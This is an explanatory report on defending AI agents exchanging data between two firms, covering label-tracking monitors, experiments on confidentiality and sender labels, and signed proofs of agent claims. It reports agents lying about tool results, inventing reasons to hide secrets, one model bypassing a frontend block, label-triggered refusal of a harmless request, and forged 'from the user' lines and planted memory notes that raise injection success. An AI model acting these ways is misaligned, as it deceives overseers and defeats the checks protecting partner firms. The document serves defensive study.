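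Kairos uses a coarser rule for stored data, giving any location the agent writes to the merged labels of everything the agent has read so far. Without this rule, an agent could remove a label by saving data and reading it back later. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes one session that saves a financial forecast to memory and ends, and a later session that copies the forecast into a report. Fides has information only from the second session, so it cannot connect the report to the original source. NeuroTaint, the paper's proposed tracker, stores the labels with the memory and recovers the connection.

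Hempel and colleagues call tracking individual values through a model's inference an open problem. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes the same difficulty for agents in general. Labels can disappear when models paraphrase and combine their inputs, but treating everything derived from untrusted data as untrusted could prevent agents from doing much of their useful work.

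### Tests with simulated tools

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on 629 attack cases from AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the oracle. They compared it with CaMeL and with Progent, which restricts tool calls using a policy that a language model derives from the task.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
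| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, refusing all deferred actions | about the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

The last row shows that the labels provided nearly all the security in this test, while the oracle allowed useful work that the labels alone would have blocked. In runs without attacks, the policy released 83% of actions by itself, and the oracle refused only one of the actions sent to it.

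Kairos had more difficulty with longer tasks, such as the 60 in AgentDyn, where the agent must revise its plan as it learns more. Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

In AutoDojo, an attacker rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. These attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases against Kairos and 52.4% with no defence. Those that got past Kairos exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's. "Do what Calder's specification requires" would be such a task.

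The overhead was modest. Calls to the oracle increased the number of tokens processed by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. In separate timings, the boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request.

However, the benchmarks did not test that boundary. Their tools exist only in a program's memory, so Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that turned each tool call into an event for the monitor. The policy could then specify which argument of each tool named the recipient. A real boundary shows only files and requests, so a policy there can express fewer rules. Each configuration ran once, and no test involved a second firm.

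### Sources that nobody has labelled

Kairos gives an unlisted source a default label. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, leave the label open until it matters. APPA checks tool calls at a gateway, for example in front of MCP servers. Its labels consist of a set of permitted readers and a level of trust. If a tool has no label, APPA records the gap in a partial label:

(established label, unresolved sources)

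When data from two places combines, APPA joins the established labels and merges the lists of unresolved sources. The agent can keep working until an action depends on the missing information. APPA then runs a cast, a routine that gives the source a definite label, subject to a limit on how permissive that label may be. If no suitable cast exists, APPA blocks the action.

Suppose Northfield's agent reads a fatigue strength from a new, unlabelled test portal at Calder. The agent can use the value to compare brackets and draft a wall thickness. APPA has to determine whether the portal is trusted only when the agent tries to change the production drawing, which requires trusted data.

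Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if every cast is sound, labelling late allows no action that complete labelling in advance would have blocked. A cast is sound if the label λ it returns is at least as restrictive as the correct label λ*. Combining each with the established label L preserves this order, so L ⊔ λ is at least as restrictive as L ⊔ λ*, and any action that passes the check with λ would also pass with λ*. If a cast is unsound, an action may pass that should have failed, though the cast's limit still caps the error.

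The correct label for Calder's result depends on whether Calder ran the test, which a cast at Northfield cannot detect. If Northfield sets the limit at "untrusted", the cast is sound for integrity, but the drawing stays blocked. If Northfield allows "trusted", the proof holds only if Calder is honest and careful. Partial labels save Northfield from judging data that never affects anything important, but somebody still has to judge the rest.

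Kravchenko and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 episodes with APPA, using three models and two benchmarks. The agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of episodes in AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, and 87% to 91% in Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios the researchers designed to test APPA's own features. Two configurations of Fides completed only 36% to 46% of episodes on Bench-Corp and allowed attacks in 26% to 35%. But the researchers' Fides policies left out several restrictions that the scenarios tested, such as exact recipients. On AgentThreatBench with ordinary prompts, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed more episodes with one Fides configuration (72.5%) than with APPA (64.2%).

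They did not use AgentDojo, partly because current models resist its attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed none of them in 160 unprotected episodes. Kairos's large improvement on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of how much it would help a current model.

Much of APPA's utility came from helping the agent recover after a block. APPA lists permitted recovery plans, which may include sending a disposable copy of the agent to read untrusted material and return an answer in a fixed format. With Luna on Bench-Corp, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without these copies, and to 35% without the recovery plans. The copies require control over what the model reads, so a firm with a closed agent might be unable to use them. The experiments did not test APPA without casts, so they are a weak test of partial labels.

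### Label creep over five messages

An observer outside the agent can avoid missing a secret that went into a sum by assuming that every output depends on everything the agent has read. This resembles the high-water mark, a rule that Clark Weissman introduced in 1969, under which a file takes the highest secrecy level of any file currently open. Over time, files drift towards the highest level. For example, if somebody writing a confidential report looks up a word in an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary becomes confidential.

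*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies this drift, usually called label creep, in agents. Hempel and colleagues considered applying the cautious rule to all outgoing actions, but found that it would defer nearly all of them once the agent had read untrusted data.

In the joint bid, Northfield's monitor would treat everything from Calder as untrusted and follow the reader lists that the firms have agreed. The possible readers are Northfield, Calder, the laboratory and the customer.

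| Message | New data in Northfield's agent | Permitted readers afterwards | Integrity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Northfield asks for the bracket's fatigue strength | its own task | all four | trusted |
| 2. Calder sends the strength | the strength | all four | untrusted |
| 3. Northfield asks for Calder's monthly capacity | none | all four | untrusted |
| 4. Calder answers 600 brackets | the capacity | Northfield, Calder, laboratory | untrusted |
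| 5. Northfield sends its unit cost | the cost sheet | Northfield, Calder | untrusted |

Every later output is both untrusted and secret from the laboratory and the customer. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no further reading can undo this.

Suppose the agent next tries to tell the laboratory that Thursday's call has moved to Friday. The monitor blocks the message even though it contains no secret. Calder already allows the laboratory to see its capacity, so only Northfield's restriction on its own cost prevents the message from being sent. Northfield can therefore declassify the message without Calder's consent. Someone at Northfield should read it first, and would be responsible if it revealed the cost.

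The agent also tries to put a wall thickness in the production drawing. This needs endorsement, and one of Northfield's engineers should take responsibility because Northfield guarantees the housing. The engineer would have to check and endorse the thickness itself, not just the strength, because the agent had also read Calder's other message before calculating the thickness.

The agent should not make this decision. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of labelled agents, an endorsement has no effect if untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. Endorsement also leaves confidentiality unchanged, so the laboratory still could not receive the thickness.

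Finally, the agent tries to send the customer a price and a delivery date. As in the decentralised label model, both firms must agree to declassify, though here Northfield's own software could release the bid without Calder's agreement. A "yes" from Calder's agent may not be enough. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that restricting a source to "yes" or "no" doesn't give it authority to approve a release. Northfield needs the answer from someone Calder has authorised to give it.

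Both Kairos and APPA keep such exceptions narrow. An approval covers one action and leaves the labels unchanged, so a revised price would need another approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. The message about Friday's call would then be labelled as carrying almost no information about the cost, though it is hard to see how anyone outside a closed agent could make the estimate.

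Firms can also reduce label creep by dividing work among agents. Gregory and colleagues simulated teams of agents, without language models, mostly on 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each. They measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. The share fell when more agents took part and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. It was higher when messages went through a central coordinator, which collected the labels of whatever it passed on. But adding agents added connections to monitor, and even the best arrangement did not prevent label creep. Gregory and colleagues conclude that declassification is still necessary.

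Northfield could use an agent that never sees the cost sheet to handle appointments, and the message to the laboratory would then go out. Northfield cannot split the work on the bid this way, because the bid needs both firms' figures.

### After the cost reaches Calder

As a receiver, Northfield can run its own agent inside Kairos without Calder's help and treat Calder's messages as untrusted. This makes it much harder for those messages to control which recipient or command the agent chooses. Northfield would still need evidence from Calder to check whether the fatigue strength is correct.

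Northfield is in a much weaker position as a sender, because the guarantee in Kairos requires control of every channel and Northfield controls only its own end of one. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes another system for controlling agents and lists control of a recipient after delivery among the things that system does not provide.

Part of Northfield's restriction would be lost even in its own policy, because a clearance in Kairos, like a list of readers, cannot limit use of the cost to this bid. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar loss when a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person and the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service then checks that permission correctly but can still deliver the wrong thing to the wrong person.

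Labels can follow data from one agent to another if the same software controls the channel between them. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) reports a test in which one agent passed an untrusted instruction to another through such a channel, and the software blocked the second agent's dangerous call. A message that bypassed the software would have had no such protection, so Calder would have to run the software on all its channels.

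Even if Calder ran Kairos, Calder would write the policy, and the cost would count as public unless that policy listed Northfield as a sensitive source. Even if it did, the agent could still tell a Calder employee the figure, because Kairos does not restrict what an agent tells its own user. If Calder bids 39 euros next year, Northfield's records will show only that it sent the cost to an approved recipient.

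## Two experiments on language models that read labels

In Fides and Copilot CLI, a monitor enforces the labels however the language model interprets them. If Calder's agent has no monitor, the confidentiality label on Northfield's housing cost is only a line of text in the agent's conversation. The model reads the label along with the figure and may ignore it. Two experiments from 2026 measured how much difference such a line makes.

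Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, put confidentiality labels on customer records and checked whether models copied the records into messages to another agent. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, put integrity labels on messages from another agent and counted how often models complied with a malicious request. Mahapatra's labels are part of the data, like a label Northfield might send with its cost. Han's labels come from the receiving firm's own software, which Northfield could set up to mark whatever arrives from Calder.

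### One record, three headers

Mahapatra wrote ten customer records for settings such as healthcare billing and payroll. Each contains six invented values: a name, an email address, a phone number, an account number, an internal note and a credential token, which works like a password. Each record has three versions, identical except for the header and a meaningless reference number. One version begins "CONFIDENTIAL - INTERNAL ONLY", another begins "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE", and the third has no header.

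In each trial, the test software fetched a record over MCP and showed it to a model. The model then made one decision, to send a message to a remote agent over A2A or to stop. A standing policy prohibited it from sending confidential, internal or sensitive content unless the user or the task explicitly authorised this. Mahapatra ran every version four times on each of four models, for 480 trials in all, and counted a disclosure if any of the six values appeared word for word in the outgoing message.

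The table gives the number of disclosures in 40 trials, followed in brackets by the number of trials in which the model sent any message.

| Model | Confidential header | No header | Public header |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 (10) | 0 (12) | 5 (14) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 (21) | 0 (20) | 0 (25) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 (38) | 0 (36) | 10 (39) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 (1) | 5 (5) | 37 (37) |

With the public header, Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed something in 92.5% of trials, Luna in 25%, Sol in 12.5% and Terra in none. Claude Sonnet 5 copied at least one value every time it sent a message, so the header mainly changed whether it sent one. Luna nearly always sent a message, whatever the header, but usually left the values out.

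The models relied only partly on the public header. They mostly copied names and account numbers, but copied the credential token in only one of the 160 trials with that header.

The same values appeared under both headers, so at least one header was wrong. A record with a customer's phone number and a credential token would hardly be public. The 37 disclosures therefore give a rough idea of what that model, under that policy, might disclose if someone mistakenly or dishonestly labelled private data "public".

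### Why the confidential header showed so little

Three of the models disclosed nothing from the records without a header, so their results cannot show whether a confidential header reduces disclosure. Claude Sonnet 5's disclosures fell from five without the header to one with it, but the difference came from three records, and the other seven showed no change. Mahapatra does not treat this drop as evidence either way.

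The public header had room to raise disclosures by almost the full scale. Disclosures rose for all ten records with Claude Sonnet 5, seven with Luna and four with Sol.

The baseline was probably low because the policy already required the models to hold back sensitive content, and a name beside a phone number looks sensitive even without a header. To measure how well labels protect secrets, an experiment needs a situation in which models often give away unlabelled ones.

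*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested instructions to the agent instead of labels on data. In its simulated company, agents divide up tasks on behalf of employees. Two employees have said in private messages that they want to avoid a certain colleague, and the other agents keep asking why these employees won't take a task. Without an instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the agents disclosed the preference. A moderate instruction reduced this to 29%, and a strong, specific one to 1%. Each figure comes from 140 agents running on seven open-weight models.

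Under the strong instruction, the share of agents that made no false or misleading statements fell from 38% to 21%, since an agent under pressure to explain itself could protect the secret by inventing a reason. The instruction also protected another private fact much less than the secret. In the same conversation, an employee had admitted being unprepared for one of the tasks, and 16% of agents disclosed this under the strong instruction, compared with 25% under no instruction. The agents that disclosed it treated it as work information they were free to share.

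Before posting a message, the agents tended to check it for names but not for what a reader could infer from it. Kairos has a similar gap in its search for sensitive values.

These results come from one scenario. The instructions were in the system prompt, which the agent's operator writes, so Northfield could not put them in Calder's. Instructions also do not always work so well. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that ten agents often fetched personal data their tasks did not need, and that defences in the prompt prevented only a small fraction of this.

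### Warnings about the sender

Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, attacked three frontends, the programs that assemble a model's conversation and run its tools. Attacks over A2A succeeded in 45% of trials on Claude Code, 24% on OpenClaw and 12% on Hermes. Hermes precedes every A2A message with a warning that the sender is untrusted. When Han then replaced this warning with neutral wording, the success rate of one attack rose from zero to 60% over 20 trials. That probably overstates the usual effect, because Han had chosen the combination of attack and model whose results differed most between frontends.

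The later experiment used a weak and a strong label. The weak label only identifies the message as having arrived over A2A. The strong label describes the message as untrusted and from another agent, and also includes orders to the model not to follow instructions in the message or disclose secrets. The system prompt contains a similar statement.

The attacking agent has valid credentials and tries to persuade the receiving agent to take steps that would expose a decoy file. Han tested two versions of the attack with each of the two labels, on three frontends and five models from Chinese developers. He ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 1,200 trials. One of the frontends, Claude Code, is Anthropic's product, but it ran the same five models as the other two.

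Han's main measure, the semantic breach rate, is the share of trials in which the model at least partly complied with the request, even if the frontend then blocked it. Each figure below covers 100 trials. Han ran the unlabelled trials in addition to the 1,200, but not on Hermes.

| Frontend | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Weak label, forged origin | Strong label, forged origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
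| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 86% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 49% | 52% |
| Hermes | – | 72% | 34% | 71% | 52% |

Compared with no label, the strong label reduced the breach rate by 56 percentage points on OpenClaw and 61 on Claude Code. The weak label reduced it by between a quarter and a half as much. With the strong label, the share of trials in which the decoy file actually reached the attacker fell from 73% to 18% on OpenClaw and from 68% to 2% on Claude Code.

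The choice of model mattered as much as the label's wording. With the strong label and no forgery, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 Max never complied with the request in 60 trials each, while MiniMax-M3 complied in 53% of its trials and Kimi K2.7 Code in 62%. A firm that switched its agent to a cheaper model could lose most of the label's protection even if the label stayed the same.

### Messages that claim to come from the user

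In the forged version of the attack, the attacker adds a line to claim that the message comes directly from the user. The frontend's label remains, so the model receives two conflicting plain-text statements about where the message came from.

Across the three frontends, the strong label reduced the breach rate compared with the weak label, but a forged line in the message weakened this effect. The rate fell from 61% to 25% without a forged line and from 69% to 42% with one. The interaction between label strength and forgery has an odds ratio of 2.10, so the forged line multiplied the odds of a breach by a factor about twice as large under the strong label as under the weak one. The size of this effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 3.98.

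The forged line's effect also varied widely around the average. On Claude Code, it raised the breach rate under the strong label from 13% to 52%, slightly above the rate for the same attack under the weak label. On Hermes, the rate rose from 34% to 52%. On OpenClaw, it fell from 28% to 23%, which could easily be chance. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, complied in 10% of trials on Claude Code without the forged line and 85% with it, but its rate barely changed on OpenClaw.

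Han cannot say what caused these differences, because the frontends vary in several ways at once, including their prompts and the actions they block. Even the strong label differed slightly between frontends, because its slot for the sender's name contained "remote-agent" on Claude Code and "user" on OpenClaw.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests that a forged line can work because models infer who wrote a text from how it sounds, regardless of its label.

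Mahapatra tested a different false claim, in which a message from the remote agent said that somebody had already approved a change. No model requested the change in any of the 319 trials, with or without the claim, so the test could not measure the claim's effect on such requests. The standing policy had warned the models not to trust approvals in remote messages. The claim was still associated with different behaviour in Claude Sonnet 5. It stopped without acting in 95% of trials when the message said that approval was pending, but in only 25% when the message claimed approval, often running a read-only diagnostic instead.

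### What the agent remembers

In another 320 trials, Han gave agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro a saved note about how they had handled the same request before.

| Note in the agent's memory | Semantic breach rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| The agent refused | 6% |
| The agent complied | 81% |
| Both, compliance recorded first | 41% |
| Both, refusal recorded first | 44% |

The trials combined four settings, three of which used the strong label. On Claude Code with the strong label and no forged line, a note about past compliance raised the breach rate from 10% to 80%. Conflicting notes mostly cancelled out, and their order made little difference. But on OpenClaw with the weak label, conflicting notes raised the breach rate from 55% to 80% in one order and 90% in the other.

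Han wrote the notes directly into memory and did not test whether an attacker could do so. An attacker may not be needed, though, because an agent could write such a note itself. If Calder's agent once gave the sales team a figure from Northfield and recorded that the task went well, it might give that note more weight than the label the next time. Nobody has tested this with confidentiality labels. In Han's earlier study, which used a memory left by a successful attack, marking that memory as untrusted brought refusals back to 100% over 20 trials.

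### Legitimate requests

A warning that makes a model suspicious of attackers can also make it suspicious of partners. Han tested the strong label on two harmless requests, one to summarise a public file and one to register a simple calculator as a tool. The tests used three of the models on OpenClaw and Claude Code.

OpenClaw completed all 240 trials, with or without the label. On Claude Code, the label's effect on the calculator request varied by model. GLM-5.3 completed it in all 20 trials without the label and refused in all 20 with it. DeepSeek V4 Pro's completions fell from 19 to 3, mostly because Claude Code blocked access to a sensitive file. MiniMax-M3 completed every trial with and without the label, sometimes by bypassing that block. GLM-5.3 also completed the summary in 15 trials with the label, compared with 20 without it.

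Some caution was reasonable because the calculator request, like the attack, asked the agent to add a tool. But if Northfield's agent needs Calder's agent to set up a shared calculation for the bid, the same warning could stop the work.

### How reliable the numbers are

Each experiment has a single author, and no independent group appears to have replicated either. Mahapatra had run the test once before, but that run left out the no-header version. In both runs, Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed values 90 percentage points more often under the public header than under the confidential one. Sol and Luna also disclosed more under the public header both times, and Terra showed no difference.

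Mahapatra fixed the analysis plan before running the trials and released the raw trial data. But the trials used only ten records, each repeated four times, and the repeats are not independent tests. The public header also combines "public" with "OK to share". The second phrase sounds like permission, and the policy made an exception for authorised sharing, so a header with only "public" might have had less effect.

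Exact-match scoring is easy to check but misses paraphrases. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) examined 200 outputs from a different set of agents and found that 100 disclosed something meaningful, 12 of which exact matching had missed. This limitation matters most for Luna, which sent 38 messages about confidential records. Any of them could have described an internal note without quoting it.

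Han used a language model to judge the outcome of each of the 1,200 trials twice. The two judgments matched in 92.4% of trials, and a person decided the rest. In Han's earlier study, the judge matched human decisions on 94% of 90 sample trials and identified every successful attack. But agreement between two passes of one model does little to rule out errors that both passes share, and the same model had also played the attacker.

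A bigger problem is that Han measured the unlabelled baselines on different days from the labelled conditions, and factors unrelated to the labels changed between those days. On OpenClaw without a label, the same attack succeeded in 35% of trials in the earlier study and 73% in the later one. Possible causes include unannounced model updates and a lower limit on the length of one model's output.

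Han therefore repeated part of the comparison within a single day, alternating between no label and the weak label. The weak label reduced the breach rate from 87% to 77% on OpenClaw and from 73% to 57% on Claude Code. Both reductions were smaller than in the main comparison, and with 30 trials per condition neither was statistically significant.

There was no same-day test of the strong label, so the figures of 56 and 61 points could be far off. The effect is probably real, since it appeared on all three frontends and was larger than the shift between the two studies. The forgery results may understate the danger, because Han's attacker used one line and did not change it after failures. Han notes that attackers who adapt have broken most published defences of this kind.

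### A label inside an untrusted message

The two experiments support the narrow conclusion that a plain-text label can change what a model does, sometimes greatly, but does not enforce anything. A "public" label on data that should stay private can make disclosure more likely than no label. So if somebody at Calder replaced Northfield's confidential header with a public one, the agent might disclose a figure it would otherwise have withheld.

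Northfield has less evidence that its own confidential header would help. The clearest reductions in disclosure came from instructions in the system prompt, which Calder controls. Calder also has good reason to put something like Han's strong label on messages from Northfield, and that label tells the model not to follow instructions in them. A model that took the label literally might ignore Northfield's request not to show the 40 euros to the sales team. However, the label also tells the model to protect secrets, which could lead it to withhold the figure anyway. Neither experiment tested the two kinds of label together.

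Cryptographic proof of origin would address the forged line if software outside the model checked the proof. Han does not extend the results to messages with such proof. The proof would not make Calder's model follow Northfield's header.

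## Proof-Carrying Messages: evidence attached to claims

In Han's experiment, one forged line could weaken a strong warning label, because the model had only text to judge the sender by. Software outside the model can check a digital signature instead. The signatory computes the signature from the message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can also use the signature to show a third party who signed, so the signatory cannot easily deny it later.

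Northfield cannot tell from either assurance whether anyone at Calder tested the bracket. The signed digital credentials in W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) have the same limit, since verifying a credential does not imply that its claims are true. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) lists more such limits. For example, a matching hash shows that a document has not changed, but the document may have been wrong from the start.

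AI agents widen the gap because a planted instruction can make an agent lie, and a language model may report that a tool call succeeded when it failed. Ghosh (2026) observes in *PCM* that "a lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie". Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), therefore attaches to each claim records that the agent could not have written itself.

### A refund of 120 dollars

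In Ghosh's main example, agent A asks agent B to refund 120 dollars on order 81. A makes three claims: Alice approved refunds of up to 200 dollars on this order, the refund tests passed, and A fetched the order from a particular server. Under A2A or MCP, B has only A's word for all three.

PCM adds a signer, a service that holds all the keys and that the agent cannot control. The signer also keeps an append-only log, to which it can add records but from which nobody should be able to remove them. The refund then works like this:

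1. A asks the signer for authority to request refunds. The signer puts the exact terms to Alice, and she approves them. The signer logs her answer and issues a signed grant.
2. A needs the tests run, so it passes the command to an executor, a separate program that runs the command and reports the result to the signer over its own channel. A fetches the order through the executor too.
3. The signer logs each event and periodically signs a checkpoint, which contains the size of the log and a hash that depends on every record in it.
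4. A writes its message to B and attaches the grant, the log records that support each claim, and a short proof that each record is in the log.
5. The signer signs the whole message, after checking that the sender named in it really is A. It adds the time and a number that it uses only once.
6. B checks the signatures, the proofs and the records without contacting A or the signer. It also checks that the message is addressed to B and that it has not received the same message before.

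The executor in step 2 matters because an agent can also run a command itself and report the result. The signer logs such reports but marks them as the agent's own claims. Only the signer can set this mark. If an agent writes "recorded by the executor" inside its report, B's software ignores that part of the record.

B gives each claim one of three verdicts. A claim is proven if a record written by someone other than the agent establishes exactly what the agent claimed. It is unproven if there is no evidence, if the only evidence is the agent's own report, or if the evidence shows less than the agent claimed, such as an attempt to connect to a server when the agent claimed it connected. It is failed if the claim is malformed, the proof does not verify, or the records don't support the claim.

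B rejects the message if any claim fails. If no claim fails but some are unproven, B may accept the message, relying on A's word for the unproven claims. An honest sender that loses its evidence therefore can't prove its claims, but it doesn't appear to be lying. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, all 60 came out as unproven rather than rejected.

Much of PCM's specification deals with records that are genuine but misleading. An agent can run a command that starts the tests and then reports success whatever the result, so PCM counts a claim about such a command as failed. An agent also names its own calls, so it could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve the read, and then cite her approval. PCM requires three linked records for an approval: Alice's answer, the question the signer asked her, and the call that the question was about. PCM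 also compares what she approved with what A is now requesting.

### Authority that can only shrink

Alice's grant allows refund requests of up to 200 dollars on order 81 for one hour. In the main example, A cannot pass the grant on. If Alice had allowed A to do so, A could ask the signer for a smaller grant for another agent, such as one for up to 150 dollars on the same order for half an hour. The signer would refuse a grant for 250 dollars, one that lasted longer than Alice's, or one that left out the order number.

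Each condition in the original grant must follow from a condition in the new one. If S₀ is the set of requests that Alice approved and Sₙ is the set allowed after *n* delegations, then

Sₙ ⊆ … ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

The test is deliberately crude. PCM does not accept "at most 81" and "at least 81" together as a substitute for "exactly 81", even though they mean the same thing, because a fixed table of comparisons is easier for different programs to apply identically. The receiver repeats the signer's checks on the whole chain, so it can detect when a signer has mistakenly issued a wider grant. It cannot detect that Alice has changed her mind, because PCM has no way to revoke a grant, so the signer limits the original grants to 24 hours.

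### A log of eight records

The proof in step 4 uses a Merkle tree, which arranges hashes in pairs. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from some data, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Take a log of eight records, with hashes L1 to L8. The signer hashes neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those results, until one value is left:

```
H12 = hash(L1, L2)    H34 = hash(L3, L4)
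H56 = hash(L5, L6)    H78 = hash(L7, L8)

H1234 = hash(H12, H34)    H5678 = hash(H56, H78)

root = hash(H1234, H5678)
```

The signed checkpoint contains the root and the number of records. To prove that record 6 is in the log, the sender supplies the record and three hashes: L5, H78 and H1234. The receiver hashes record 6 to get L6 and then works upwards:

```
hash(L5, L6)        = H56
hash(H56, H78)      = H5678
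hash(H1234, H5678)  = root
```

If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, record 6 was in the log when the signer signed. A forged record would give a different L6 and so a different root. The proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes for a log of *n* records, which is three for eight records and 20 for a million.

Calder can prove one event to Northfield without revealing the other seven records in its log, but Northfield cannot tell what those records contain.

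### 712 false messages

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, 712 of which contained lies of 16 kinds. The messages came from real runs in which test suites passed or failed, programs fetched pages and wrote files, and configured identities answered approval requests. Ghosh labelled each message by what had happened, not by any verifier's verdict.

PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10, or 1.4%. All 10 cited stale evidence, meaning a genuine record of something that was no longer true. In five cases, the sender cited a passing test run, but the same tests had failed after a later code change. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that a later call had overwritten.

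PCM also accepted 69 of 83 honest messages, marked 12 as unproven, and wrongly rejected two. The 12 were unproven because the agent cited an approval without asking for the check that the approval covered the request. In the two rejected messages, the agent claimed only to have reached a web server, which it had, but the executor logged the call as failed because the server returned a "not found" error.

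For the comparison with other protocols, Ghosh built models from their specifications. Fetch.ai's uAgents and the HTTP signature standard authenticate the sender. SCITT is a standard for logging signed statements about supply chains. AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent carry signed authorisations for purchases.

| Receiver | What the model checks | False messages accepted (of 712) |
|---|---|---|
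| Plain A2A | nothing | 712 |
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | the signature on the card | 712 |
| uAgents | sender's signature, intended recipient | 702 |
| HTTP signatures with replay checks | sender's signature, repeated messages | 682 |
| SCITT | whether the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Verifiable Intent | signed authorisation, certified user key | 509 |
| AP2 | signed authorisation | 504 |
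| AP2, SCITT and HTTP signatures together | all three sets of checks | 365 |
| PCM | records, approvals, signatures and repeats | 10 |

SCITT did well against forged records but accepted true records cited for false claims, because it has no rule about which record supports which claim. AP2 and Verifiable Intent caught most of the lies about authority but none of the 450 lies about tests, servers and files, which they were not meant to cover.

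The ranking needs independent confirmation because Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the kinds of lie, built the benchmark and wrote the models of the competitors. Ghosh also used the benchmark to improve PCM. In the first full run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, 13 of which did not involve stale evidence. Six used an approval given for a smaller or different request, such as a 5-dollar approval used for a 50-dollar refund. Ghosh fixed these faults, added 47 messages to test the fixes, and ran the benchmark again.

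The 1.4% false-acceptance rate also depends on how many of each kind of lie the benchmark contains. PCM caught none of the 10 messages that relied only on stale evidence, and a benchmark with 100 of them would presumably have produced 100 false acceptances. Ghosh had set a target of zero and reports the result as a failure. The more useful finding is probably that PCM marked as unproven all 72 claims supported only by the agent's own report.

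The test also showed that programs can interpret the same claim differently. Some software reads the internet address 0127.0.0.1 as beginning with 87, because a leading zero can mark a number in base eight, while macOS reads it as beginning with 127. PCM at first certified that the agent had contacted an address it had never reached. It now treats any ambiguous address as unproven, and two separately written verifiers agreed on all 926 messages.

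PCM is equally strict about requests. Each request names its format by the hash of the document that defines that format, so an edited definition counts as a different format. Northfield and Calder could use such a format to specify the unit and test method for a fatigue strength.

### Calder's laboratory result

PCM has only four types of claim: a test command succeeded, a person approved something, an agent reached a server, or an agent wrote a file. None of them fits a fatigue test. With the last type, Calder's agent could prove that it had written a report with certain contents, even if it had copied them from a brochure. The firms would need a new type of claim, with exact rules for when it is proven. For example, they could agree that an executor must read the strength directly from the laboratory's database.

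This check would catch an agent that took the figure from a supplier's brochure, whether by mistake or because of a planted instruction. No executor record would match, so the claim would be unproven and Northfield's monitor could keep the figure labelled untrusted. In the decentralised model, a label shows who vouches for a figure but not why, and Proof-Carrying Messages supply part of the reason. Ghosh recommends running the check before the language model sees the message, so that no forged line can influence the model. The check takes about a millisecond.

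It would not detect that a Calder employee had typed the brochure figure into the database, because the executor would read the figure correctly and the claim would be proven.

It also wouldn't stop Calder itself from lying. If Calder runs the signer, its administrators can log a test that never took place. Anyone with the signer's key can also sign messages and grants in the name of any agent in the log. Northfield is therefore trusting Calder instead of Calder's agent. This helps, because a stranger's email can hijack an agent but not usually a whole firm. In the joint bid, though, Northfield also needs protection from Calder's own carelessness and self-interest.

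Stale evidence would be a problem even with an honest signer. Say the bracket passed in March, Calder changed its steel supplier in May, and a second test failed in June. Calder's agent can still prove the March result. Northfield could refuse evidence older than a set age. If Calder told it about changes to the bracket, Northfield could also refuse evidence older than the last change.

Ghosh has designed, but not yet built, two further safeguards. The first would make the sender include every record from the cited event up to the moment of signing, within the same run (one session of an agent). This adds about a kilobyte per record. It would reveal a failure in June only if that failure belonged to the same run as the pass in March, which seems unlikely. The second would record exactly which version of the code the tests ran on. For a bracket, the equivalent would be recording the design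 revision and the batch of steel.

### A signer outside Calder

An outside company could run the signer and the executor. Calder could then no longer invent or alter records, but someone at the outside company could. The executor would still read whatever database Calder pointed it to. The outside company would also handle confidential data. PCM's log does not store the details of a tool call in readable form, but the signer has to read them before it allows or refuses the call. If Calder's agent used the 40-euro cost in a calculation, the outside company would receive that figure.

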